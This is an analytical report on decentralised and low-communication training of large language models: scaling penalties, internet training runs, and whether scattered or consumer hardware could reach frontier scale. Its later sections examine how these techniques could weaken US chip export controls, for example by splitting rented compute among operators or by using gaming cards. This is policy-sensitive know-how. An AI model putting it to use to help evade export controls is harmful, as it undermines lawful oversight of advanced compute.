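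There is less evidence on quality. Avraham and colleagues wanted to show that the system works, not to build a strong model, so they judge the model mainly by its training loss, which ended at 2.41. A reference run on a dedicated cluster reached a slightly lower loss over its 27,000 steps, while the full run lasted 60,000. The reference run used the same compressed design and sparse averaging, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines but not of compressing data to fit through slow links.

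Training of Pluralis-8B also ended early, at step 60,000 of a 154,900-step learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the updates as training goes on. The full schedule was long enough for one pass through the 1.3-trillion-token dataset, and the model would probably have improved with more training. Finishing the schedule at the same speed would have taken about three months in total.

Earlier runs on consumer cards were smaller. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a public run in 2025 that also split the model into stages and had 7.5 billion parameters. This was probably Node0, Pluralis's previous run. The paper also describes a job that volunteers finished in 22 days on consumer hardware, which would have taken over three months on a server with eight of Nvidia's older V100s. The largest model known so far to have been trained mainly on consumer cards over the internet has 8.6 billion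 parameters, or about 12 billion counting the uncompressed model that its weights represent.

### What infrequent synchronisation costs

The cleanest measurements of lost quality come from controlled experiments on smaller models. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling laws to DiLoCo in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. These formulas predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training. Going from one replica to eight raised the error about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. A developer who spreads a run over eight sites would therefore need about 50% more compute to get an equally good model.

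Google's newer results are better than that. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, eight learners matched standard training on benchmarks at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. The most detailed comparison uses a 5-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens. Standard training averaged 70.1 on seven text benchmarks and Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8. On image tasks, they scored 58.7 and 58.8.

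Benchmark averages are noisy, but a gap of 0.3 points is small. Google's 2-billion-parameter model, trained on 128 billion tokens, averaged about 60 on text benchmarks, and the 5-billion-parameter model scored ten points higher with about 20 times the compute. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute between those two results, a 1.5-fold cut in compute would lower the average by about 1.4 points. Part of the improvement over the older scaling law may come from the short synchronisation interval, since every fragment of the model synchronised once every 24 steps.

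The results for mixture-of-experts models are slightly less clear. A model with 2.8 billion active parameters averaged 67.9 on text when trained with Decoupled DiLoCo and 68.4 with standard training. Google's researchers attribute the differences to noise, which is plausible for most of them. But on describing photographs, the model scored 84.5 and 84.9 in two Decoupled DiLoCo runs and 89.0 with standard training, so that loss may be real.

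Developers with slower connections face a harder choice between idle GPUs and a worse model. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues tested ordinary DiLoCo with eight replicas. With 100 inner steps between synchronizations, final perplexity was 18.7, and GPUs on 200-megabit links would work 53 percent of the time. At 500 steps the GPUs would work 85 percent of the time, but perplexity worsened to 22.7. At 1,000 steps the figures were 92 percent and 28.2. Doubling the replicas to 16, at 100 steps, raised perplexity to 20.0 and would leave the GPUs working only 34 percent of the time.

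Low-communication training can also save time when spare chips come and go. Google simulated this with a 2-billion-parameter model, starting with four learners and adding up to 12 more for parts of the run while holding total compute fixed. With the extra 12, Decoupled DiLoCo, the low-communication method, finished in 62 percent of the original time, compared with 80 percent for standard training and a theoretical best of 50 percent. With smaller additions, standard training took longer than it would have without the spare chips, because moving the model to new machines and synchronising with them took more time than the extra chips saved.

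*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a second-hand account of a 12-billion-parameter model trained with Google's Decoupled DiLoCo across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model reportedly matched single-site training on standard benchmarks, though the account gives no scores. Training reportedly used 236 times less bandwidth than synchronous training would have. The links were up to 25 times the minimum speed that Pluralis asked of its contributors.

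## Could anyone reach frontier scale with scattered or consumer hardware?

The largest frontier training runs use about 2,000 times as much compute as the largest known run over the internet. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’Ai?* (2026), which cites a New York Times graphic based on Epoch AI's estimates. Covenant-72B, the internet run, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP over roughly 91 days, or about 6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that rate, the same network would need about 520 years to match Astra.

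Astra's total is an outside estimate, and other models may have used more. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for one model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, and projects 2 × 10^28 by 2028. More is public about the hardware. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, there are already plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next.

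### Is internet training catching up?

In its December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found that the compute of decentralised training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year. Frontier training was growing about 5 times a year. If both rates held, decentralised training would gain a factor of four every year:

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

A 1,000-fold gap, the rounded figure in the analysis, would close in five years. A 2,000-fold gap would take five and a half years, the time Epoch AI gives.

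The 20-fold rate is high in large part because growth started from a small base. Epoch AI's figures imply that the largest project of 2020 used roughly 10^18 FLOP. Growth has since slowed. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the largest run grew eightfold in about 16 months, or a little under fivefold a year. At 20-fold a year, it would have grown 54-fold, to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

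Growth in frontier training compute has probably slowed a little too. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the compute of the largest known run only doubled in the 14 months before Astra. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts average growth since 2020 at 5 times a year. Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as Consilience 40B, the largest internet run of 2025 (2.9 × 10^23 FLOP), and Astra used about 2,100 times as much as Covenant-72B, so the gap between frontier and internet runs has widened slightly.

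A few runs are weak evidence for a trend, and one well-funded project could change it. The forecast is also very sensitive to the growth rate. If decentralised runs grow tenfold a year instead of twentyfold, they take 11 years to catch up, and if they grow fivefold, they never do.

### Is the limit bandwidth or chips?

Epoch AI expects bandwidth to be the smaller problem. INTELLECT-1 used only 100 inner steps and 8-bit compression. Sending only a quarter of the values, at 4 bits each, would let the same links support a model eight times as large. Developers usually give a larger model proportionally more training tokens, so compute grows with the square of model size and would rise 64-fold. Continuing to train while the data travels could double the model size again and quadruple the compute. Together, these changes would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25, still 65 times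 less than Astra. Covenant-72B's much stronger compression suggests that the same links could support even larger runs, although nobody has combined all these methods in a large run.

Chips are harder to come by. Epoch AI compared Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, with Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta. It put Templar at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second and Fairwater at about 3 × 10^20, about 300 times as fast. But Covenant-72B accumulated its compute at only about a fifteenth of Epoch AI's figure for Templar, so that figure may reflect the rated speed of the GPUs rather than what they delivered. Based on the speed of the finished run, Fairwater is nearly 5,000 times as fast.

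### How much computing power could people pool?

Epoch AI used two earlier projects to guess how large a pooled network could get. One is Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Running at that rate for 100 days would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4 and about a fiftieth of Astra.

As Kryś and colleagues point out, protein simulation and AI training are very different kinds of work, so the raw FLOP figure doesn't carry over. The number of participants may be a better guide. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, averaging about 8 TFLOPS each. An RTX 5090 sustained 238 TFLOPS in the Puro-2B run, and the machines in Pluralis-8B averaged about 100. At 100 TFLOPS each, 280,000 machines would do about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days,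 a quarter of Astra's total. That assumes the project matches Folding@home's peak participation and that everyone has a high-end card and runs it day and night.

The other project is Bitcoin. Epoch AI values the network's machines and buildings at about $30 billion, based on 943 exahashes per second of mining capacity at $30 million per exahash per second. The same money would pay for roughly a one-gigawatt AI data centre, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's mining chips can't train models, so the comparison only indicates how much money an open network can attract when it pays its participants, as Covenant-72B's does. But the $30 million figure comes from IREN, a listed company that builds mining sites, and a training network that paid as well as Bitcoin would probably attract companies like IREN rather than hobbyists.

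From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their current compute, and that today's growth rate could last three to six years. But at Epoch's own figure of 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase would take only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase only 2.8. The frontier would grow about 97-fold in those 2.8 years, so decentralised training would still be about 20 times behind when it reached the upper limit. This limit is a stronger reason to doubt that decentralised training will catch up than the growth rates alone, because it applies even if the 20-fold rate continues.

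Many AI chips are outside the frontier labs. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (each equal in computing power to one Nvidia H100). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers used about 6.1 million of them, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also puts their share at probably under half. But most of the rest is not freely available to a volunteer project. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in The New York Times that American companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta control about 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. Anyone else who wanted a large share would have to rent it from these companies at the market price.

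The computing power outsiders would need to reach the frontier also keeps growing. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Frontier training has grown faster, so each year's largest run takes a larger share of the world's chips.

### How much compute does scattering waste?

A scattered run may also need more compute to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI took the 1.5-fold penalty that Charles and colleagues measured for eight DiLoCo replicas, extended it to 10,000 nodes and got a factor of six. The calculation assumes that each doubling of the number of replicas raises the compute needed by the same percentage:

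extra compute factor = replicas^0.195

The exponent is log 1.5 ÷ log 8, which works out at about 14 percent more compute per doubling.

| Replicas | Compute needed for the same quality |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times |
| 50 | 2.1 times |
| 100 | 2.5 times |
| 1,000 | 3.8 times |
| 10,000 | 6 times |

The last row extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Going from one replica to eight takes three doublings, and going from eight to 10,000 takes more than ten. The experiments also used small models.

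Newer results are mixed. With eight learners, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo almost matched standard training, so the penalty may be much smaller than 1.5 at that scale. But in Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues' tests, 16 replicas performed clearly worse than eight, and Covenant-72B never averaged updates from more than 20 peers at a time.

Training may also run into trouble well before 10,000 replicas, because adding replicas divides the batch into smaller portions. Split among 10,000 replicas, DeepSeek's batch of about 60 million tokens would leave each with only about 6,000 tokens per step, which would make their updates noisy. A larger total batch would help, but with diminishing returns.

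If 100 machines share each copy of the model, 10,000 machines hold only 100 replicas, and the estimated penalty falls to 2.5. The machines in each group then have to exchange activations over their slow links, so this reduction depends on methods like Pluralis's compression.

Even a sixfold penalty would not by itself rule out reaching frontier scale. At the growth rates Epoch AI assumes, it would delay catching up by about 1.3 years.

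### Volunteers with gaming cards

To match Astra in 100 days, a network has to sustain about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second. That takes about 490,000 RTX 5090s at the Puro-2B speed, or about 1.2 million machines at the speed Pluralis got from its contributors. Any loss of quality raises the number of machines needed.

Gaming cards are cheap for their speed. Luo and colleagues' price for the Puro-2B run works out to about $0.31 per card per hour, compared with about $4 an hour to rent an H200. An H200 would have to sustain about 3,100 TFLOPS to match the gaming cards' arithmetic per dollar, but its rated peak is about 2,000 even in 8-bit arithmetic. The two prices may not cover exactly the same things, but the difference is large.

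Memory requirements offset much of that advantage. Holding the 34 TB training state of a model the size of Kimi K3 in GPU memory would take more than 1,000 RTX 5090s. Offloading it to host memory could reduce this to about 130 PCs with 256 GB each, but the cards would then have to stream a mixture-of-experts model, the hardest kind to stream efficiently. A developer could instead train a smaller model on more tokens, but would lose some of the benefit of the compute.

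Volunteers' machines are unreliable. The Pluralis-8B run had about 60 contributors' machines online at a time, and machines left 607 times in 40 days, so a machine stayed for about four days on average. Google's simulation of a 1.2-million-chip cluster assumed that each chip fails once a year. If 1.2 million machines left as often as Pluralis's did, the network would lose more than three every second. The software can route around departures, but every replacement has to download its part of the model before it can start work.

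Power is less of an obstacle when each card is in a different home. At 575 watts each, 490,000 cards would draw about 280 megawatts, which is a lot for one site but little for that many homes. Running one card for 100 days takes 1,380 kilowatt-hours, or about $235 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Some volunteers would cover that themselves, but a network of this size would probably have to pay participants.

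Someone also has to organise all this hardware. Covenant-72B's validator left about 30 percent of submitted updates unused, and Pluralis supplied 44 machines of its own to keep its run going. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that the main startups in this field had raised about $145 million in total. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so the startups' combined funding would cover little more than a day of that spending.

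Some researchers think reaching frontier scale this way is close to impossible. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argued in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier runs on ordinary computers. Part of his argument is about latency, the delay on every message. Data in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and each connection adds delay.

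Latency matters very little to replicas that synchronise every 20 minutes, because a signal crosses 4,000 kilometres of fibre in about 20 milliseconds. It matters much more when chips synchronise several times a second, and it slows down a model split across a long chain of home computers, as small cards require. So Erdil is probably right about gaming PCs for now, but his argument is much weaker against groups of servers that each hold a full replica.

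Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 over the internet but used a centralised setting for INTELLECT-3, a larger fine-tuning and reinforcement learning run.

### A company or state with many mid-sized sites

An organisation with its own data-centre GPUs avoids most of these problems. Suppose it wanted to match Astra in 100 days using 50 ordinary-sized sites, each holding one replica. Epoch AI assumes that frontier data centres achieve 30 percent of their peak 8-bit performance, or about 600 TFLOPS per H100-equivalent. At that rate, one large site would need about 193,000 H100-equivalents. The estimated 2.1-fold penalty for using 50 replicas raises the total to about 413,000, or roughly 8,300 per site.

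At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing capacity of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which drew 1.9 gigawatts, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, each of the 50 sites would draw about 9 megawatts, less than a tenth of what the largest runs of 2025 needed in one place. At $4 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the 100-day run would cost about $4 billion. Doing the same run at a single site would cost a little under half of that.

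The connections look manageable too, because a developer could probably use existing commercial lines if its sites synchronised less often and compressed the data they sent. Transformer argues that linking many small data centres would take huge amounts of new fibre, and that governments could easily spot the construction, but this applies to standard training. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a step every 37 seconds (about 235,000 steps in 100 days), sending every gradient in 32 bits would take about 2,400 gigabits per second in each direction at every site. Synchronising once every 24 steps in 4 bits, as in Google's experiments, would take about 13 gigabits per second, a speed already sold commercially. This estimate assumes the method works at that scale, but nobody has tested it with 24 steps between synchronisations on a model larger than 9 billion parameters, about 300 times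 smaller.

The remaining obstacle is getting 413,000 H100-equivalents, about 2.6 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could deliver frontier compute, even across several locations. A state could do it if it had the chips. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American data centre, according to Epoch AI, or about 105,000 H100-equivalents. Four such sites would be enough for the run, although getting the chips to fill them would be the hard part.

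So a training run scattered over mid-sized sites is technically plausible at today's frontier scale, but only for an organisation that could nearly afford to do it in one place. Because scattering doubles the cost, the reason to do it would be to get around a power shortage or to avoid attention.

### Frontier labs linking their own data centres

The big companies already train across several sites. Known cases include GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.5 and, according to Transformer, Google's first Gemini model. The companies have not said how far apart the sites were. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

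With their own fibre, these companies may not need low-communication training. The 2,400 gigabits per second in the example above is far too much for an ordinary commercial connection, but a dedicated fibre route can carry it. Each site could hold its own replica and synchronise at every step, with no loss of quality. DiLoCo would still save them money on fibre and make a run less fragile.

As an example of where this could lead, Epoch AI describes a 10-gigawatt training run split into blocks of about a gigawatt each. At OpenAI's 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 10 gigawatts would power about 9 million of them. In 100 days they could do about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 50 times Astra's total. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, a run of that size would come in early 2029.

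For now, labs seem to prefer a single site when they can get one, as OpenAI did for Astra. Sites are growing quickly. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI. A run using all of them could match Astra's training compute in about 13 days. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a 100-day run would outgrow Colossus 2 around the end of 2027. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, would be large enough until about mid-2028.

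## Do these techniques weaken export controls on chips?

US export controls limit the speed of the chips China can buy, and neither memory offloading nor low-communication training makes a chip faster. But the rules have also limited other properties, including the speed of a chip's links and memory, and software can work around some of those limits.

### What the rules measure

BIS turns a chip's computing speed into a score called total processing performance:

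score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations. At their rated speeds, Nvidia's A100 scores about 5,000, the H100 and H200 about 16,000, and Rubin at least 64,000. The table shows the main limits that BIS has set since October 2022.

| Rule | What BIS tests | Limit |
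|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing score and speed of links to other chips, both together | 4,800 and 600 GB per second |
| October 2023 | Processing score alone | 4,800 |
| October 2023 | Processing score with performance density | 1,600 with a density of 5.92 |
| December 2024 | Bandwidth density of HBM | 2 GB per second per square millimetre |
| January 2026 | Processing score and memory bandwidth, which decide whether a sale to China gets case-by-case review | Below 21,000 and below 6,500 GB per second |

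Performance density is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from replacing one fast chip with several small ones. If a manufacturer splits a design that scores 6,400 into four chips that score 1,600 each, all four are far below the 4,800 threshold. But each has a quarter of the area, so its density is the same as the original design's. If the original design was dense enough, the small chips need a licence too.

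A buyer could still use chips that score just under 1,600, which none of the processing limits cover. Offloading and low-communication training would both make it easier to combine these chips, but a frontier training run would need very many of them. Each chip does at most 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If it achieved 30 percent of that, as Epoch AI assumes for frontier data centres, matching GPT-6 Astra's training compute in 100 days would take about 1.9 million chips, compared with about 193,000 H100s.

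### The limit on links between chips

The first of these rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence only for chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips, not counting traffic to their own working memory. A fast chip with slow links was therefore legal to sell to China without a licence.

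Nvidia soon made two such chips: the A800, an A100 with slower links, and the H800, an H100 with slower links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia cut the bandwidth of the H800's NVLink, which connects the GPUs in a server, from 900 to 400 GB per second. The H800's link to the host server adds 128, for a total of 528, still under the bandwidth limit. Nvidia also reduced the chip's speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. For AI, the H800 was as fast as the H100, and it scored more than three times the performance limit.

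DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. The experts sat on different servers, so the GPUs had to send every token's data across the network and back in each layer. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this communication would have taken about as long as the computation itself. DeepSeek's engineers dealt with it in several ways:

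1. They did not split individual layers across GPUs during training, because that method depends most on NVLink. They gave each GPU a few consecutive layers and, within those layers, a few whole experts.
2. They put eight network cards in each server, one per GPU, at 400 gigabits per second each. That made the network between servers only about four times slower than the H800's NVLink.
3. They restricted which experts a token could use. Each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, and in the worst case those would sit on eight different servers. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The data crossed the network once per server, and NVLink carried it to the right GPUs from there.
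4. They hid the remaining communication behind computation. Two streams of work pass through the model from opposite ends, and while a GPU computes on one, it exchanges data for the other.

As a result, communication between experts added almost no time. But DeepSeek had to reserve up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks for communication, keep two copies of the model's weights for the two-stream schedule, and write some of the code in Nvidia's low-level instruction language. Few companies could have done this in 2024, though DeepSeek has since published much of the code.

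The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped its link-speed test in 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that chips below the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. From November 2023, any chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence, however slow its links were, which covered both the A800 and the H800. An update to the agency's *BIS updated public information page on export controls* (2022) attributes the change to public comments, recent technology and BIS's own analysis of the first rule's effects. DeepSeek-V3 came out a year later and showed that BIS had been right about the training capability of such chips.

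The H800 is the clearest case of software reducing the effect of a hardware limit, but it did not involve low-communication training. DeepSeek's GPUs were in one cluster and synchronised at every step. DiLoCo and similar methods reduce the traffic between replicas, while the 2022 rule limited the links between GPUs in the same server. A replica of a large model still needs fast links between its GPUs. Each participant in Covenant-72B, for example, had at least eight GPUs connected at full speed.

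Offloading could remove even that need, since a GPU that streams a whole model from host memory can act as a replica by itself. For a cluster and a model the size of DeepSeek's, this would take about 8 TB of host memory per GPU and create 2,048 replicas. If the penalty for extra replicas keeps growing at the rate Epoch AI assumes, the run would need about 4.4 times as much compute, a much larger increase than DeepSeek's workarounds required.

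Slow links also reduce performance more when a model is in use than when it is training. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3 can produce at most about 67 tokens per second for one user if its experts communicate at 50 GB per second, and about 1,200 at 900 GB per second, the speed of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. These are theoretical limits, and the second is untested, but they suggest that link speed still matters for a service that has to answer quickly.

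### Why offloading doesn't replace HBM

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product in December 2024. Chinese companies that design their own AI chips need HBM, and the limits on finished chips didn't stop them from buying it. According to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS reasoned that HBM provides the memory capacity and bandwidth that AI models need. The controls also cover some HBM made outside the United States. Under BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025), exporters based in the United States and certain allied countries can still ship slower types, below 3.3 GB per second per square millimetre, if they meet further conditions.

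Offloading makes up for a shortage of memory capacity, but the HBM rule is based on bandwidth. By Yuan and colleagues' figures, an H200 has roughly 50 to 112 MB of memory on the processor itself, while a single layer of Qwen2.5-72B takes up 1.8 GB. The processor therefore has to read the layer from HBM piece by piece, along with the activations. HBM can supply this data at 4,800 GB per second, but the link to host memory carries only 128 GB per second, so a processor working directly from host memory would spend most of its time waiting. Layer streaming is practical only because each weight crosses the slow link just a few times per step and HBM carries the rest of the traffic.

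A Chinese chipmaker that is short of HBM can't use offloading to get by with much less of it. HBM comes in stacks, and each stack adds both capacity and bandwidth. A chip with half as many stacks has half the capacity and half the bandwidth, and host memory can replace only the capacity.

Training can tolerate somewhat slower memory, though. Zhao and colleagues explain that processing many tokens at once takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read, so the processor's speed is usually the limit. Gaming cards don't use HBM. The RTX 3090 that fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model in Yuan and colleagues' test uses GDDR6X, a cheaper kind of memory. A chipmaker could combine GDDR with a lot of host memory to build a usable training chip that the HBM rule doesn't affect, although it would probably be slower than one with HBM.

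Companies that already have plenty of HBM gain less from offloading. In *HyperOffload* (2026), moving part of DeepSeek-V3's training state out of the chips' own memory cut the time per training step by 2 to 12 percent, depending on the speed of the link.

### Running models takes more memory bandwidth

A model that is answering a user produces one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read all the weights in use. For one user this gives a simple limit:

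tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights in use

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, or 37 GB at one byte each. If several users share the chip, it can read the weights once to process a token for each of them, but it has to read each user's conversation separately. To avoid recomputing everything, the chip stores a record of each earlier token and reads all of that conversation's records again for every new one. Zhao and colleagues put the size of each record at about 70 KB, or 7 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

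The table gives the resulting limits for different kinds of memory, using Yuan and colleagues' bandwidth figures. The last column gives total tokens across all users.

| Memory | GB per second | Tokens per second, if reading the weights is the limit | Tokens per second, if reading 100,000-token conversations is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200's HBM | 4,800 | 130 | 680 |
| GH200's host memory | 512 | 14 | 73 |
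| Ordinary server's host memory | 200 | 5 | 28 |
| Fast NVMe disk | 14 | 0.4 | 2 |

An H200's HBM could therefore serve up to about 29 people with long conversations at 20 tokens per second each, since reading the weights 20 times a second takes 740 GB per second and each conversation another 140. Ordinary host memory could give one such person only about 4.5 tokens per second. (DeepSeek-V3 doesn't fit on one H200, so in practice several would share the work.)

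Host memory is still fast enough for one person who can tolerate slow output. Zhao and colleagues report that KTransformers runs the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second on a roughly $10,000 server with a consumer GPU. At one byte per weight, this speed would require about 740 GB per second of memory bandwidth, so the software probably compresses the weights further. A company with millions of users would need far more bandwidth than such servers have.

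Limits on memory bandwidth could also slow reinforcement learning, the kind of training that slow network links affect least. Reinforcement learning spends much of its compute generating the model's attempts at problems. That work is the easiest to distribute over the internet, but it also needs the most memory bandwidth.

The 2022 and 2023 chip limits did not cover memory bandwidth, and Nvidia took advantage of that with its next chip for China, the H20. The H20 scored only about 2,400 on the controls' measure of processing performance, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running models. The US government began requiring a licence to export it to China in April 2025.

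The January 2026 rule directly accounts for memory bandwidth. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that now qualify for case-by-case review. Rubin exceeds both limits about threefold, and chips above the limits still face a presumption of denial in most circumstances, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

In 2023 BIS stopped unlicensed sales of the H800, which Nvidia had deliberately weakened for China. Since January 2026 it has been willing to consider licences for the H200, which is as fast as the H800 and has faster memory and full-speed links. This is a large change in policy, although BIS does not have to approve H200 sales.

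### Gaming cards

The 2023 rule exempted chips that scored below 4,800 if they were not designed or marketed for data centres. BIS wanted to keep the limits from covering more ordinary graphics cards as they got faster. A data-centre chip with the same score could need a licence, or at least advance notice to BIS. Exporters could also ship gaming cards that scored 4,800 or more to China under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. They had to notify BIS before the first shipment, and BIS had 25 days to object.

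Nvidia's RTX 4090 scored slightly more than 4,800, so Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that scored slightly less. The newer RTX 5090 is faster than either.

The main weaknesses of gaming cards for AI training are their small memory and lack of fast direct links to other cards. Offloading largely solves the first problem, and low-communication training helps with the second. The exemption for gaming cards is therefore the part of the US rules that these techniques weaken most. The MegaTrain tests and the Pluralis-8B and Puro-2B runs all used gaming cards.

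RTX 4090s sustained roughly 117 TFLOPS per card with offloading in Yang, Lin and colleagues' tests. At that rate, about 6,200 cards could do the arithmetic to train a model like Llama 3 70B in 100 days, if splitting the work among them caused no slowdown. A medium-sized company could buy and house that many cards. Matching Astra in the same time would take about a million. So the exemption probably lets a determined buyer train models a few years behind the frontier, but it does not offer a realistic way to reach the frontier.

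BIS seems to have expected some of this, since in the 2023 rule it asked for comments on how to identify chips that wouldn't be a concern for training large AI systems. A tighter limit on gaming cards would also affect millions of people who just want to play games.

### Scattered clusters and the supercomputer rule

US rules also restrict a wide range of goods when they are destined for a supercomputer in China, including some that otherwise need no licence. Under the BIS definition, a supercomputer must be capable of at least 100 petaflops (10^17 FLOP per second) in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 in 32-bit, and must fit within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a large hall. When a commenter asked how closely connected the machines had to be, BIS replied that computers linked over the internet across long distances would not meet the definition.

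The legal definition of a supercomputer was reasonable in 2023, because nobody had trained a large model on chips spread across separate sites. Covenant-72B has since been trained over the internet on about 135 top data-centre GPUs at a time. A Chinese organisation could in principle spread a much larger pool over many buildings and never own a supercomputer in the legal sense. This would mainly help it buy gaming cards, slower chips and ordinary server equipment, because restricted chips need a licence whether or not they are part of a supercomputer.

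### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them. In 2023, Heim and Egan pointed out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that the export rules did not stop these companies from renting restricted chips from a cloud provider. BIS had already said it was concerned about this.

Heim and Egan argued that renting out chips was in some ways easier to control than selling them. Once a chip is exported, the seller has little say over who uses it or how, which is why some researchers want chips that can report their location. A cloud provider knows how much computing each customer uses, because it bills them for it, and it can cut a customer off at any time. Heim and Egan recommended identity checks for very large users and opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They also wanted the government to watch smaller users, in case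 someone split a large job among several providers to stay below the limit.

The remote-access rule that took effect in November 2026 covers large rentals of this kind. Because it counts linked data centres together, an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. It is less clear how the rule applies to a customer who rents from ten unrelated operators and links the rented hardware over the internet using low-communication training.

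Splitting a training run among several operators seems able to keep each one under a limit on computing capacity. If the limit is around 10^20 operations per second, as in Executive Order 14110, and 8-bit operations are counted, one operator could supply about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Matching Astra in 100 days with ten replicas would take about 300,000 in total, or 30,000 per operator, including the extra compute that Epoch AI's scaling estimate implies. Before low-communication training, ten data centres without dedicated fibre between them could not have done this efficiently.

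The run would be hard to keep secret, though. At $4 an hour for each H100-equivalent, it would cost about $2.9 billion, and ten operators would each have a Chinese-controlled customer renting tens of thousands of GPUs for the same three months. BIS could also decide that such sites count as linked. At frontier scale, low-communication training probably weakens the remote-access rule more than any other export control, but only if the operators and BIS don't share information.

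### Does total computing power still limit China?

Low-communication training lets a country use chips that would otherwise be too scattered to work together. Suppose China had ten equal data centres connected only by ordinary commercial lines. If they couldn't cooperate, the largest possible training run would be limited to one site. With low-communication training, all ten could take part, and the run could be about 6.4 times as large after allowing for the estimated penalty. Google's experiments with Decoupled DiLoCo, which mixed two generations of its own chips in one run, suggest that the sites wouldn't all need the same hardware. Chinese researchers are also developing low-communication methods, including DiLoCoX, by Qi and colleagues.

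Kryś and colleagues reply that these methods change how developers can use compute but don't reduce the amount they need. They expect export controls to stay relevant for the foreseeable future, partly because the biggest companies can also adopt any improvement in scattered training. A sixfold gain from pooling would also happen only once, since pooling only brings existing chips into use. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so the gain would equal a little over a year of growth.

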